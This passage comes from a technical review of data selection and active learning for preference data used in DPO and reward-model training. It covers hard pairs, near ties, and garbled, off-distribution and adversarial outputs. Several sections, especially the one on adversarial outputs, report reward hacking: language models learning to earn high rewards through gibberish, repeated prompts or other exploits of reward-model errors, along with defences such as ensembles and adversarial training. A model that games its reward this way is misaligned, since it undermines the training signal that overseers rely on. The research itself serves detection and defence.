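A preference label records which output won but not by how much. *ResponseRank* (2025) tries to recover the strength of a preference from indirect signals such as response time, since people often decide faster when their preference is strong. It compares times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's answers, because some people are slower than others. This could help developers find near ties without paying for repeated labels. It would be less useful for pairs on which annotators hold opposing views, because each annotator might answer quickly. Response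 times are also available only after someone has labelled the pair.

### Removing difficult pairs

The largest test of removal here concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO gives each output an implicit reward, which is its log probability under the model being trained minus its log probability under the starting model, multiplied by a constant. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula to raise the preferred output's implicit reward relative to the other output's.

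*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) first tests whether some pairs are consistently hard to learn. The researchers trained each of four models on ten different subsets of the data and recorded when each model learned to separate the outputs in 300 held-out pairs. The models learned the pairs in much the same order across runs. To rank a whole dataset with less compute, the researchers trained models on one half, measured their loss on the other half, and averaged the results over three random splits. For each of the four models, this average loss correlated at about 0.93 with the time needed to learn a pair.

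They then trained only on the easiest pairs, keeping 50% of UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, and 60% of a smaller, cleaner one. All four models did better on both datasets than when trained on all the pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a stronger one, win rates were 9% to 16% higher than with ordinary DPO. Showing the easy pairs in order of difficulty made little difference, so most of the gain came from leaving out the hard ones.

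The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because Gao and colleagues chose to keep 50% of UltraFeedback after seeing results on the same 805 test prompts, though with a different judge. Their approach also resembles selecting for the lowest holdout loss, which did worse than uniform selection in Mindermann and colleagues' experiments. But that rule kept only a tenth of each batch and probably discarded many more useful items.

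To find out whether the hard pairs were labelling errors, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40%. This didn't help, and they concluded that label noise was not the main problem. But flipping also makes the correct labels wrong, so it reduces errors only if more than half of the labels were wrong to begin with. The test would also miss near ties, whose labels are close to random and stay that way when flipped. They ran it on the cleaner dataset, so it is even weaker evidence about UltraFeedback, where other researchers had already found wrong labels.

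Comparing model sizes gives better evidence of missing skills. On the cleaner dataset, a model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of pairs, and one with 14 billion did best with 81%. These figures are approximate because they are the peaks of fitted curves. About 17% of the pairs seem to have helped only the larger model. Near ties and wrong labels would not explain this well, because a larger model could not predict those labels either. The hardest 19% could contain any of the three kinds of pair, as well as ones that need a still larger model.

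*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports a similar pattern for reward models. It sorted about 17,000 dialogues from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, by their loss during training, much like drawing a data map. Reward models trained on the half with the lowest loss converged faster and generalised better than those trained on the half with the highest or most variable loss. On WinoGrande, by contrast, training on the most variable third had worked best, possibly because its labels were carefully checked, so variability was less likely to come from noise.

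Hard pairs may still be worth keeping. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained models on 5,000 pairs from each of several difficulty levels, measured by the gap between the outputs' quality scores. Under ordinary DPO, pairs with smaller gaps led to slower training and lower win rates. Even so, the paper argues for training on these pairs differently instead of discarding them, and cites earlier work in which filtering them out made models less trustworthy. A win rate on general prompts could easily fail to reflect this loss. For example, a correct answer and one with a subtle error may get similar scores even when the difference matters a lot to a user.

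All these methods, like a data map, need labels first, so they can improve the training set but not save any of the label budget.

### A rule that avoided near ties and still failed

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection during online DPO, in which the model being trained keeps generating new outputs for labelling. At each step, the current model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a judge model labelled some pairs of answers. The random baseline chose pairs uniformly. The active rule worked in two stages:

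1. Keep the prompts for which the model's answers have the highest entropy.
2. Among those, select the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to the much stronger Skywork and three versions of GPT-5. Another judge, Beaver, was built to assess safety. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, as well as average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. They ran each setting three times.

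The paper's tables contain 27 comparisons of win rates.

| Judge | Comparisons | Random ahead | Active rule ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5 versions | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection brings little or no benefit. But with GPT-5 as judge, active selection seems to have done harm, because random selection led by 3 to 19 points. The largest gap was for a Qwen3 model, which won 85.1% of comparisons after random selection and 66.4% after active selection. Each figure varied by only about a point between runs.

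Some of the other gaps come from training runs that broke down. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness prompts with Beaver, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9. Two normal runs and one that lost about 28 points would give roughly these figures. Active selection avoided this breakdown, and Oh and colleagues suggest that it may stabilize fragile training. Their results on general instructions weaken that suggestion, because two of the three models trained with Skywork lost more than 9 points on average under both methods.

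Near ties don't readily explain why the active rule failed, because its second stage selects for the largest reward difference. If anything, the rule risks collecting labels that the model could already predict. At a reward difference of 4, the model assigns a 98% probability to one response being preferred.

The rule's inputs may also have been poor. The implicit reward measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting point, so at the first step every implicit reward is zero and the second stage has no basis for ranking. Early differences in reward may therefore be weak evidence of quality. In the first stage, the entropy estimate adds up uncertainty over every word of an answer, which probably favours prompts with long answers. It would also favour open-ended prompts with many good answers, where a judge's choice may be a matter of taste.

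Oh and colleagues credit the models' pretraining instead. They argue that a modern model already has most of the abilities it needs and needs only light steering, so almost any sample of its own answers is informative enough. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the amount of pretraining. They also tried only one active rule. Because their labels came from models, the study shows little about stable disagreements between people.

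The active rule also took 20.2 times as long as random selection to select pairs and update the model, at 180.93 seconds per cycle compared with 8.95. The extra time matters a lot when a cheap model supplies the labels. If paid experts supplied them, three minutes of computing would probably cost less than the labels, and even a modest saving in labels could justify it.

### Comparing good outputs with bad ones

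In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found rules that did beat random selection. They had 30 language models answer each of about 60,000 prompts, and each rule chose two of the 30 answers to compare. An ensemble of 20 small networks on top of an existing reward model estimated each answer's reward and how uncertain that estimate was. A large language model judged answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

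The table shows the average difference in judge score between the preferred and rejected answers. It also shows how many points DPO added to a model's average score on four benchmarks, and how many points training added to a separate reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models.

| Rule | Compares | Score gap | Gain after DPO | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
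| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | Two answers that may be the best | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong answer and its closest rival | 0.18 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | A likely best and a likely worst answer | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on finding the best of several options, so they tend to compare strong answers with each other. They chose near ties and did worse than random selection in both tests. InfoMax is closest to an ordinary uncertainty rule. When doubt about the rewards is equal, the outcome is most uncertain near even odds, and the pairs InfoMax chose had an average gap about half that of random pairs. InfoMax did worse than random selection after DPO and slightly better for the reward model, but Melikidze and colleagues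 treat reward model differences under 2 points as noise.

The team's own rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, select pairs with large gaps, and models trained on those pairs with DPO improved far more. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs.

The advantage for reward models is much less certain. When the team repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average reward model gains were 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as the 27.8 for random selection. The gains after DPO fell only to 11.4 and 10.1, still more than twice the random result. The team had also tuned the active rules' settings on the evaluation benchmarks, while random selection had none to tune.

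Oh and colleagues also selected pairs with large reward differences, so the candidate pool probably explains much of the contrast. Their candidates for each prompt all came from one model and may have been similar in quality. Melikidze and colleagues generated candidates with models ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, which gave them plenty of bad answers to compare with good ones. When they kept only the 15 largest models, results after DPO were much worse. Their rewards also came from an ensemble built on a trained reward model, which is likely to be a better guide to quality than an implicit reward early in training.

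The labels may have contributed little to this success. Another method in the study always paired an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. It needed no labels and achieved the highest gain after DPO, 13.7 points. A developer can often guess which answer is better when the gap is large, so much of the benefit comes from pairing a good answer with a bad one. The same pairs worked poorly for training a reward model, with a gain of only 10.0 points, perhaps because the answers always came from the same two models.

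### When near ties are worth labelling

Zhao and Jun get a different result with human labels, using a rule that partly favours near ties. For each pair, they calculate a confidence interval for the reward difference. Their score is

width of the interval on each side − |predicted reward difference|

A positive score means that the interval includes zero, so the model cannot yet predict with confidence which output is better. The rule selects the pair whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero. A pair with a large predicted difference gets a low score even if the size of that difference is quite uncertain. Identical outputs score zero because their interval has no width.

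They tested it on HH-RLHF by training a linear reward function on a frozen language model, adding 50 labels at a time and averaging 50 runs. Reward functions trained with their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained with random selection or the other active rules. Plain uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with the smallest predicted difference, did poorly at first but later came close to the new rule. The reward functions trained with their rule also chose better answers from sets of eight, according to two judge models, though not every advantage was statistically clear.

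Zhao and Jun used a synthetic test to show how plain uncertainty sampling can waste labels on near ties. They made 60 easy pairs with large reward differences and 40 hard pairs with small ones. The hard pairs also had small feature differences, all in a single plane of the 15-dimensional feature space. By the formula for the information in a label, each hard pair provided less than 3% as much information as an easy one. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting the hard pairs, learned little about the other dimensions, and did much worse than random selection. They built the pool to expose this weakness, but outputs that differ by only a few words could cause the same problem in real data.

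Near ties were useful on HH-RLHF and harmful in *ActiveUltraFeedback* partly because the labels served different purposes. Zhao and Jun wanted to predict the preferred output in every pair, including close ones, and a linear function can apply what it learns from one pair to many others. DPO uses each pair to change how a model writes, and a comparison between two good answers gives little indication of what to change.

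Even in the favourable case, the number of labels needed rises quickly as the reward difference shrinks. Zhao and Jun analyse *d* unrelated pairs, where one has a small reward difference, ε, and the rest have a difference of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their rule needs about d + 1/ε² labels, whereas a rule based only on uncertainty about the reward needs d/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is about 200 labels compared with 10,000. If ε is 0.01, their rule also needs about 10,000 labels, nearly all of them for one pair. The theory assumes that no pair is an exact tie, because no number of labels could show which output in a tied pair is better.

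## Garbled, off-distribution and adversarial outputs in reward-model data

A preference pool can also contain text that breaks down into gibberish, answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and poor answers that happen to earn high rewards. A reward model has little basis for scoring these outputs, so they may seem likely to use up a label budget the way questions about text in images did.

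The image questions that Karamcheti and colleagues identified had three properties, and odd outputs waste labels in the same way only if they have all three:

1. Before labelling, the model is uncertain about the item, so the selection rule picks it.
2. After training on the label, the model still does not predict it, so similar items keep their high scores.
3. The label does little to improve predictions on the items that matter, which are the ones the model will meet in use.

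Karamcheti and colleagues directly measured the uncertainty and the failure to learn. Their evidence that the model learned little from the labels is weaker, because the removal test also removed some very easy questions.

Each item in reward-model data is a pair of outputs, so the effect of an odd output depends largely on what it is paired with. A garbled answer paired with a good one makes an easy comparison, while two garbled answers make a tie.

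### Uncertainty before labelling

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained reward models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They selected 4,096 comparisons to label, each time drawing 16 at random and taking the one that a selection rule scored highest. One rule favored the comparison closest to even odds, another favored the one on which an ensemble disagreed most, and a third followed a randomly chosen member of the ensemble for each selection. None did significantly better than random selection. The result was the same on an off-distribution test of 2,284 comparisons of news summaries.

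Gleave and Irving then checked how well disagreement predicted error, using labels drawn from a model whose probabilities they knew. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. In earlier work, a similar rule had saved labels in about three quarters of the robotics and Atari tasks. Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble did worse because all its members started from the same pretrained language model and stayed too similar.

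The news summaries were not far off-distribution, though. The largest reward model agreed with the human labels on 65.9% of the news comparisons and 64.8% of the Reddit ones. So the experiment casts doubt on selecting by disagreement in general, but gives little information about very strange outputs.

Reward models also disagree about ordinary outputs. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and scored the responses in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The median variance of the preferred response's reward ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts. Some of this variance does not affect preferences, which depend only on differences between rewards. The models also disagreed about which response was better, though much less on reasoning prompts. An odd output would have to cause more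 disagreement than this to stand out when outputs are ranked by disagreement.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models that differed only in their random seeds and compared the models' disagreement on each response with its quality, as scored by a larger reward model. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary responses but −0.70 on responses written to exploit one of the two models, so the adversarial responses with more disagreement tended to be worse.

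The second figure may mainly show that one of the two reward models still scored bad responses lower. Bukharin and colleagues produced these responses by training a language model to exploit the other reward model, earning a high reward from it and a low reward from the first, which guarantees disagreement. The exploited model gave similar rewards to both sets of responses, so most of the variation in disagreement probably came from the model that was not exploited.

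### What reward models learn from planted outputs

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents data maps of preference pairs from three datasets, WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical answers) and RLCD (synthetic dialogues). It defines confidence as the reward of the preferred output minus that of the rejected one, averaged over training epochs 2 to 5, so a value of zero means even odds.

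For most pairs, the reward margin stayed near zero throughout training. On a map like the one Swayamdipta and colleagues drew, these pairs would have a gold-label confidence of about 0.5 and little variability. An entropy rule would rank them near the top both before and after training, although they are ordinary, ungarbled pairs. Many are presumably near ties, and others may require knowledge the reward model lacks.

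Singhal and colleagues also added mismatched pairs to the data. They paired an answer that annotators had rejected with a good answer to a different prompt, and labelled the rejected answer as better because it was on-topic. These pairs increased the size of each dataset by 25%. On WebGPT's map, they formed a high-confidence group well away from the ordinary pairs. The table shows how they affected each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs and the correlation between output length and reward.

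| Dataset | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, with planted pairs | Length correlation, original data | Length correlation, with planted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 62.5% | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Stack | 70% | 72.6% | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| RLCD | 80% | 80% | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The planted pairs were easy to learn and reduced the reward model's reliance on length. Their value for training a language model was mixed. Simulated annotators preferred the new model's answers to a normally trained model's answers 58% of the time on Stack, 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD.

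*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) added off-topic responses on a much larger scale. It started with 700,000 pairs and built 14 extra pairs for each one. Eight of the 14 paired an on-topic response with an off-topic one and labeled the on-topic response as better. The other six paired two off-topic responses and labeled them as a tie.

They expected most of these pairs to be too easy, so they ran an existing reward model on a random half and kept only those where its prediction was off by at least 0.2. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs, which implies that they kept about 1.7 million of the 4.9 million planted pairs they scored. The existing model was therefore already within 0.2 of the right prediction on roughly two thirds of the scored pairs.

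Training on the combined set raised average RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on difficult chat prompts and 5 on safety prompts, but fell by 4 on reasoning. So these planted pairs improved predictions on other items, unlike labels for the word on the black car.

Off-topic responses are an imperfect stand-in for garbled text because they are fluent and make sense in another context. Gibberish should be at least as easy to tell from a good answer as off-topic responses are, but neither study tested this.

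### Garbled text

An annotator can reject a garbled answer at a glance when the other answer is readable. It is less clear whether the reward model is uncertain about the pair beforehand. Gleave and Irving note that reinforcement learning has produced gibberish that a reward model scored highly, and Bukharin and colleagues found a 70-billion-parameter reward model that rewarded nonsense in the middle of long answers. In such cases, the model may confidently prefer the wrong answer, which gives the pair low entropy.

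Suppose a pool of 60,000 pairs includes 2,000 that set a garbled answer beside a readable one, and the reward model is more uncertain about these than about any others. If annotators label 500 pairs per round, uncertainty-based selection fills the whole first batch with garbled pairs, whereas random selection would pick about 17. After retraining, the model may give the readable answer a reward 4 points higher. The entropy of its predictions on the remaining garbled pairs then falls to 0.13 bits, so uncertainty-based selection moves on to other pairs. With batches of 6,000, however, annotators would label all 2,000 before the model was retrained on any of them.

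Drawing a few random candidates for each label, as Gleave and Irving did, partly protects the label budget from garbled pairs. If 2% of a pool is garbled and always scores highest, a random draw of 16 contains at least one garbled pair 28% of the time. Garbled pairs would then take 28% of the labels until the model learned to recognise them, far more than their share of the pool but well short of a full batch.

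Labels for garbled outputs can still be useful, because the model being trained may later produce gibberish that the reward model should penalise. In open-set active learning, by contrast, a foreign image never enters the classifier's training set. But developers hardly need to pay for such labels. Singhal, Liu, Bukharin and their respective colleagues all used rules instead of annotators to label their planted pairs.

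Two garbled outputs are a worse use of an annotator's time. If the annotator has to pick one, the choice is close to a coin flip. For a reward difference of d, the average loss over the two possible labels is

−½ log₂ σ(d) − ½ log₂ σ(−d)

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is lowest, at 1 bit, when d is zero, and it rises to 1.63 bits when d is 2. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses this quantity to push the reward difference of pairs labelled as ties towards zero. Many coin-flip labels would on average teach a reward model the same thing as tie labels, but with more noise.

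When a reward model learns that two garbled outputs tie, an entropy rule becomes more likely to select similar pairs. The model might at first strongly prefer one output for a superficial reason, such as length. Once it has learned to give both outputs equal rewards, every such pair has the maximum entropy of 1 bit and stays there. BALD would avoid selecting these pairs if all the ensemble members learned the tie.

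The reward model also seems to learn little else from the tie labels. When Liu and colleagues left out their tie pairs, the resulting language model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 52.5% to 51.7%, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose from 8.31 to 8.44. Those pairs were off-topic responses explicitly labeled as ties, so forced choices between garbled outputs could well be even less useful.

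Pairs in which both outputs are garbled are therefore the garbled items most like unlearnable image questions, but they may be rare. If 5% of outputs are garbled and developers pair outputs at random, about 9.5% of pairs contain one garbled output and only 0.25% contain two, which is 150 pairs in a pool of 60,000. There would be more of these pairs if some prompts made the language model produce garbled output every time.

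### Off-distribution outputs

The value of labelling an off-distribution output depends on whether annotators can judge it and whether the finished model will produce anything similar. Suppose developers trained a reward model on everyday chat answers, and the pool contains code. A programmer can test the code and label it reliably. If the finished model is supposed to write code, these may be the most useful labels the developers could buy. If it will only summarise news, the labels are mostly wasted, even though the reward model can learn them. Entropy and disagreement don't account for what the finished model will produce, but the predictive information gain described earlier does, through its choice of target inputs.

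Annotators who cannot read code might guess which of two responses is better. Their labels would then be close to random, and a reward model that learned this pattern would predict even odds. An entropy rule would keep selecting such pairs, and the model would learn nothing from the labels, as with the question about the shelf. A better-qualified annotator could fix this, because the fault lies with the annotation rather than the output.

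They might also share a shortcut, such as preferring the longer program. The reward model could learn that easily, so its uncertainty would fall and the rule would select other items, but the model would have learned the wrong preference. Gleave and Irving describe a project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended up with a model that simply copied the opening sentences of the article. The project's researchers blamed annotators under time pressure, who treated copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. Labels like these can do more damage than unlearnable ones, and a data map would show the pairs as easy to learn.

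Something similar seems to happen with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model favoured the longer output in most of its confident predictions, including the great majority of its confident mistakes. Always choosing the longer output matches the recorded label only 56% to 63% of the time in their three datasets, so the model relied on length much more than the labels justified.

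The number of labels can understate the cost of labelling unfamiliar outputs. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take about four years of full-time work. Outputs that annotators struggle to judge probably take longer than average, so a selection rule that favours them could use up the budget well before annotators produce the planned number of labels.

### Adversarial outputs

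An adversarial output earns a high reward despite its poor quality. An uncertainty rule can easily miss it because the reward model may be confident in that reward. The table shows invented pairs, each with one bad and one good output, scored by an ensemble of two reward models. A positive difference means the model gives the bad output the higher reward.

| Pair | Reward differences | Entropy from the first model alone | Entropy of the mean prediction | BALD |
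|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models overrate the bad output | +4 and +4 | 0.13 bits | 0.13 | 0 |
| One model overrates it | +4 and −4 | 0.13 bits | 1 | 0.87 |
| Neither model has a preference | 0 and 0 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |

A rule based on the first model alone would skip both pairs with an overrated output. An ensemble reveals the mistake only when its members make different mistakes. If each member's reward is the output's true quality plus a shared error and an error of its own, the shared error raises every reward equally and so doesn't affect the disagreement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about groups of model judges. The shared error still raises the average reward, so a language model that searches for high rewards can exploit it.

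Shared errors are common enough to matter. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking, in which a language model earns high rewards by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. But some kinds of hacking remained because every ensemble member made similar errors. Ensembles generalised better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, which fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion about their own ensemble.

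*RewardUQ* (2026) counts such mistakes separately when it compares methods of estimating uncertainty. It calls a prediction "confident false" when the reward model prefers the wrong output and the confidence intervals of the two rewards do not overlap. According to the paper, model size and the choice of starting model affect performance most, and most earlier work could have done better by starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. Starting from such a model may reduce the number of adversarial outputs an ensemble misses, but it would not remove errors that all the ensemble's members inherit from it.

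Labeling adversarial outputs is valuable when developers can find them. Bukharin and colleagues paired adversarial responses with ordinary ones, labeled the ordinary response as better, and retrained the reward model with about 1,000 of these pairs added. They then searched for adversarial responses to the new reward model, added those to the training data, and retrained again. After two rounds, the same search no longer succeeded.

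Language models trained with the resulting reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary reward models. Most of the benefit was stability. In the test where a larger reward model scored quality, the best quality reached in training rose only slightly, and accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

These adversarial outputs are learnable, because a few labels corrected the reward model's predictions and made it better at scoring outputs. An uncertainty rule that skipped them would save labels in the short run but leave the reward model open to exploitation.

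Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs lowered the quality of the trained language model, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to overfitting because the pairs were too alike. The procedure also took 672 GPU hours, three times the 224 used for ordinary training. Because the search depends on disagreement between reward models, it can miss outputs that all of them overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Their robustness results therefore don't cover outputs that a disagreement-based selection rule would also miss.

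Whether an output is adversarial depends on the model, as does whether an item is unlearnable. The three large public reward models that the team examined had different weaknesses. One gave high rewards to answers that repeated the prompt, one to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and one to answers without punctuation. Bad responses that scored well on one model usually didn't score well on the others. A developer therefore could not rely on a fixed collection of bad outputs and would have to look for new ones as the reward model changed.

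An ordinary pool may hold very few adversarial outputs. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model against a reward model for three times the best number of steps, only 1% to 3% of its responses met their strict test for adversarial outputs, which required an above-average reward and quality in the bottom 5%. Most of the others were good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Better selection would help little if the pool does not contain the outputs worth labelling.

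### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have tested uncertainty rules on an unlabelled preference pool planted with garbled or adversarial outputs. Singhal, Liu and their colleagues planted outputs in labelled data but did not use a selection rule. Gleave and Irving compared selection rules on data with no planted outputs. A direct test would vary the share of each kind of output and record how many entropy, BALD and random selection chose in each round. It would also need to check whether the outputs' scores fell after retraining, and whether the labels improved predictions on ordinary pairs and on the outputs of a language model trained with the reward model.

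In the pools where Khosla and colleagues added black images with random labels, least confidence failed but BALD did well. A pool with many pairs of garbled outputs might give a similar result, since the labels on those pairs are also close to random. However, results from a small image classifier are weak evidence about a reward model built on a language model.

In the table below, "yes" means the comparison resembles the unlearnable image questions in that respect. Results marked "measured" come from experiments, and everything else is reasoning.

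| Comparison | Uncertain before labelling? | Still not predicted after training? | Teaches little about items that matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled output and readable output | Unclear; the model may be confidently wrong | Probably no | Probably no, if the trained model might produce gibberish |
| Two garbled outputs | Unclear at first; yes for entropy once the model learns the tie | Yes, if annotators must choose | Probably yes |
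| Off-topic output and on-topic output | Mostly no | No (measured) | No (measured), though the benefit varied between datasets |
| Two off-topic outputs, labelled a tie | Unclear at first; yes for entropy once the model learns the tie | No; the model can learn to predict a tie | Mostly yes (measured) |
| Off-distribution output that annotators can judge | Unclear; disagreement was a weak guide to error (measured) | Probably no | Depends on what the finished model will produce |
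| Off-distribution output that annotators cannot judge | Unclear | Yes if they guess, no if they share a shortcut | Yes, and a shared shortcut can do harm |
| Adversarial output on which reward models disagree | Yes for disagreement scores (measured, but guaranteed by the search) | No (measured) | No (measured) |
| Adversarial output that all reward models overrate | No | Unknown, but probably no | Unknown, but probably no |
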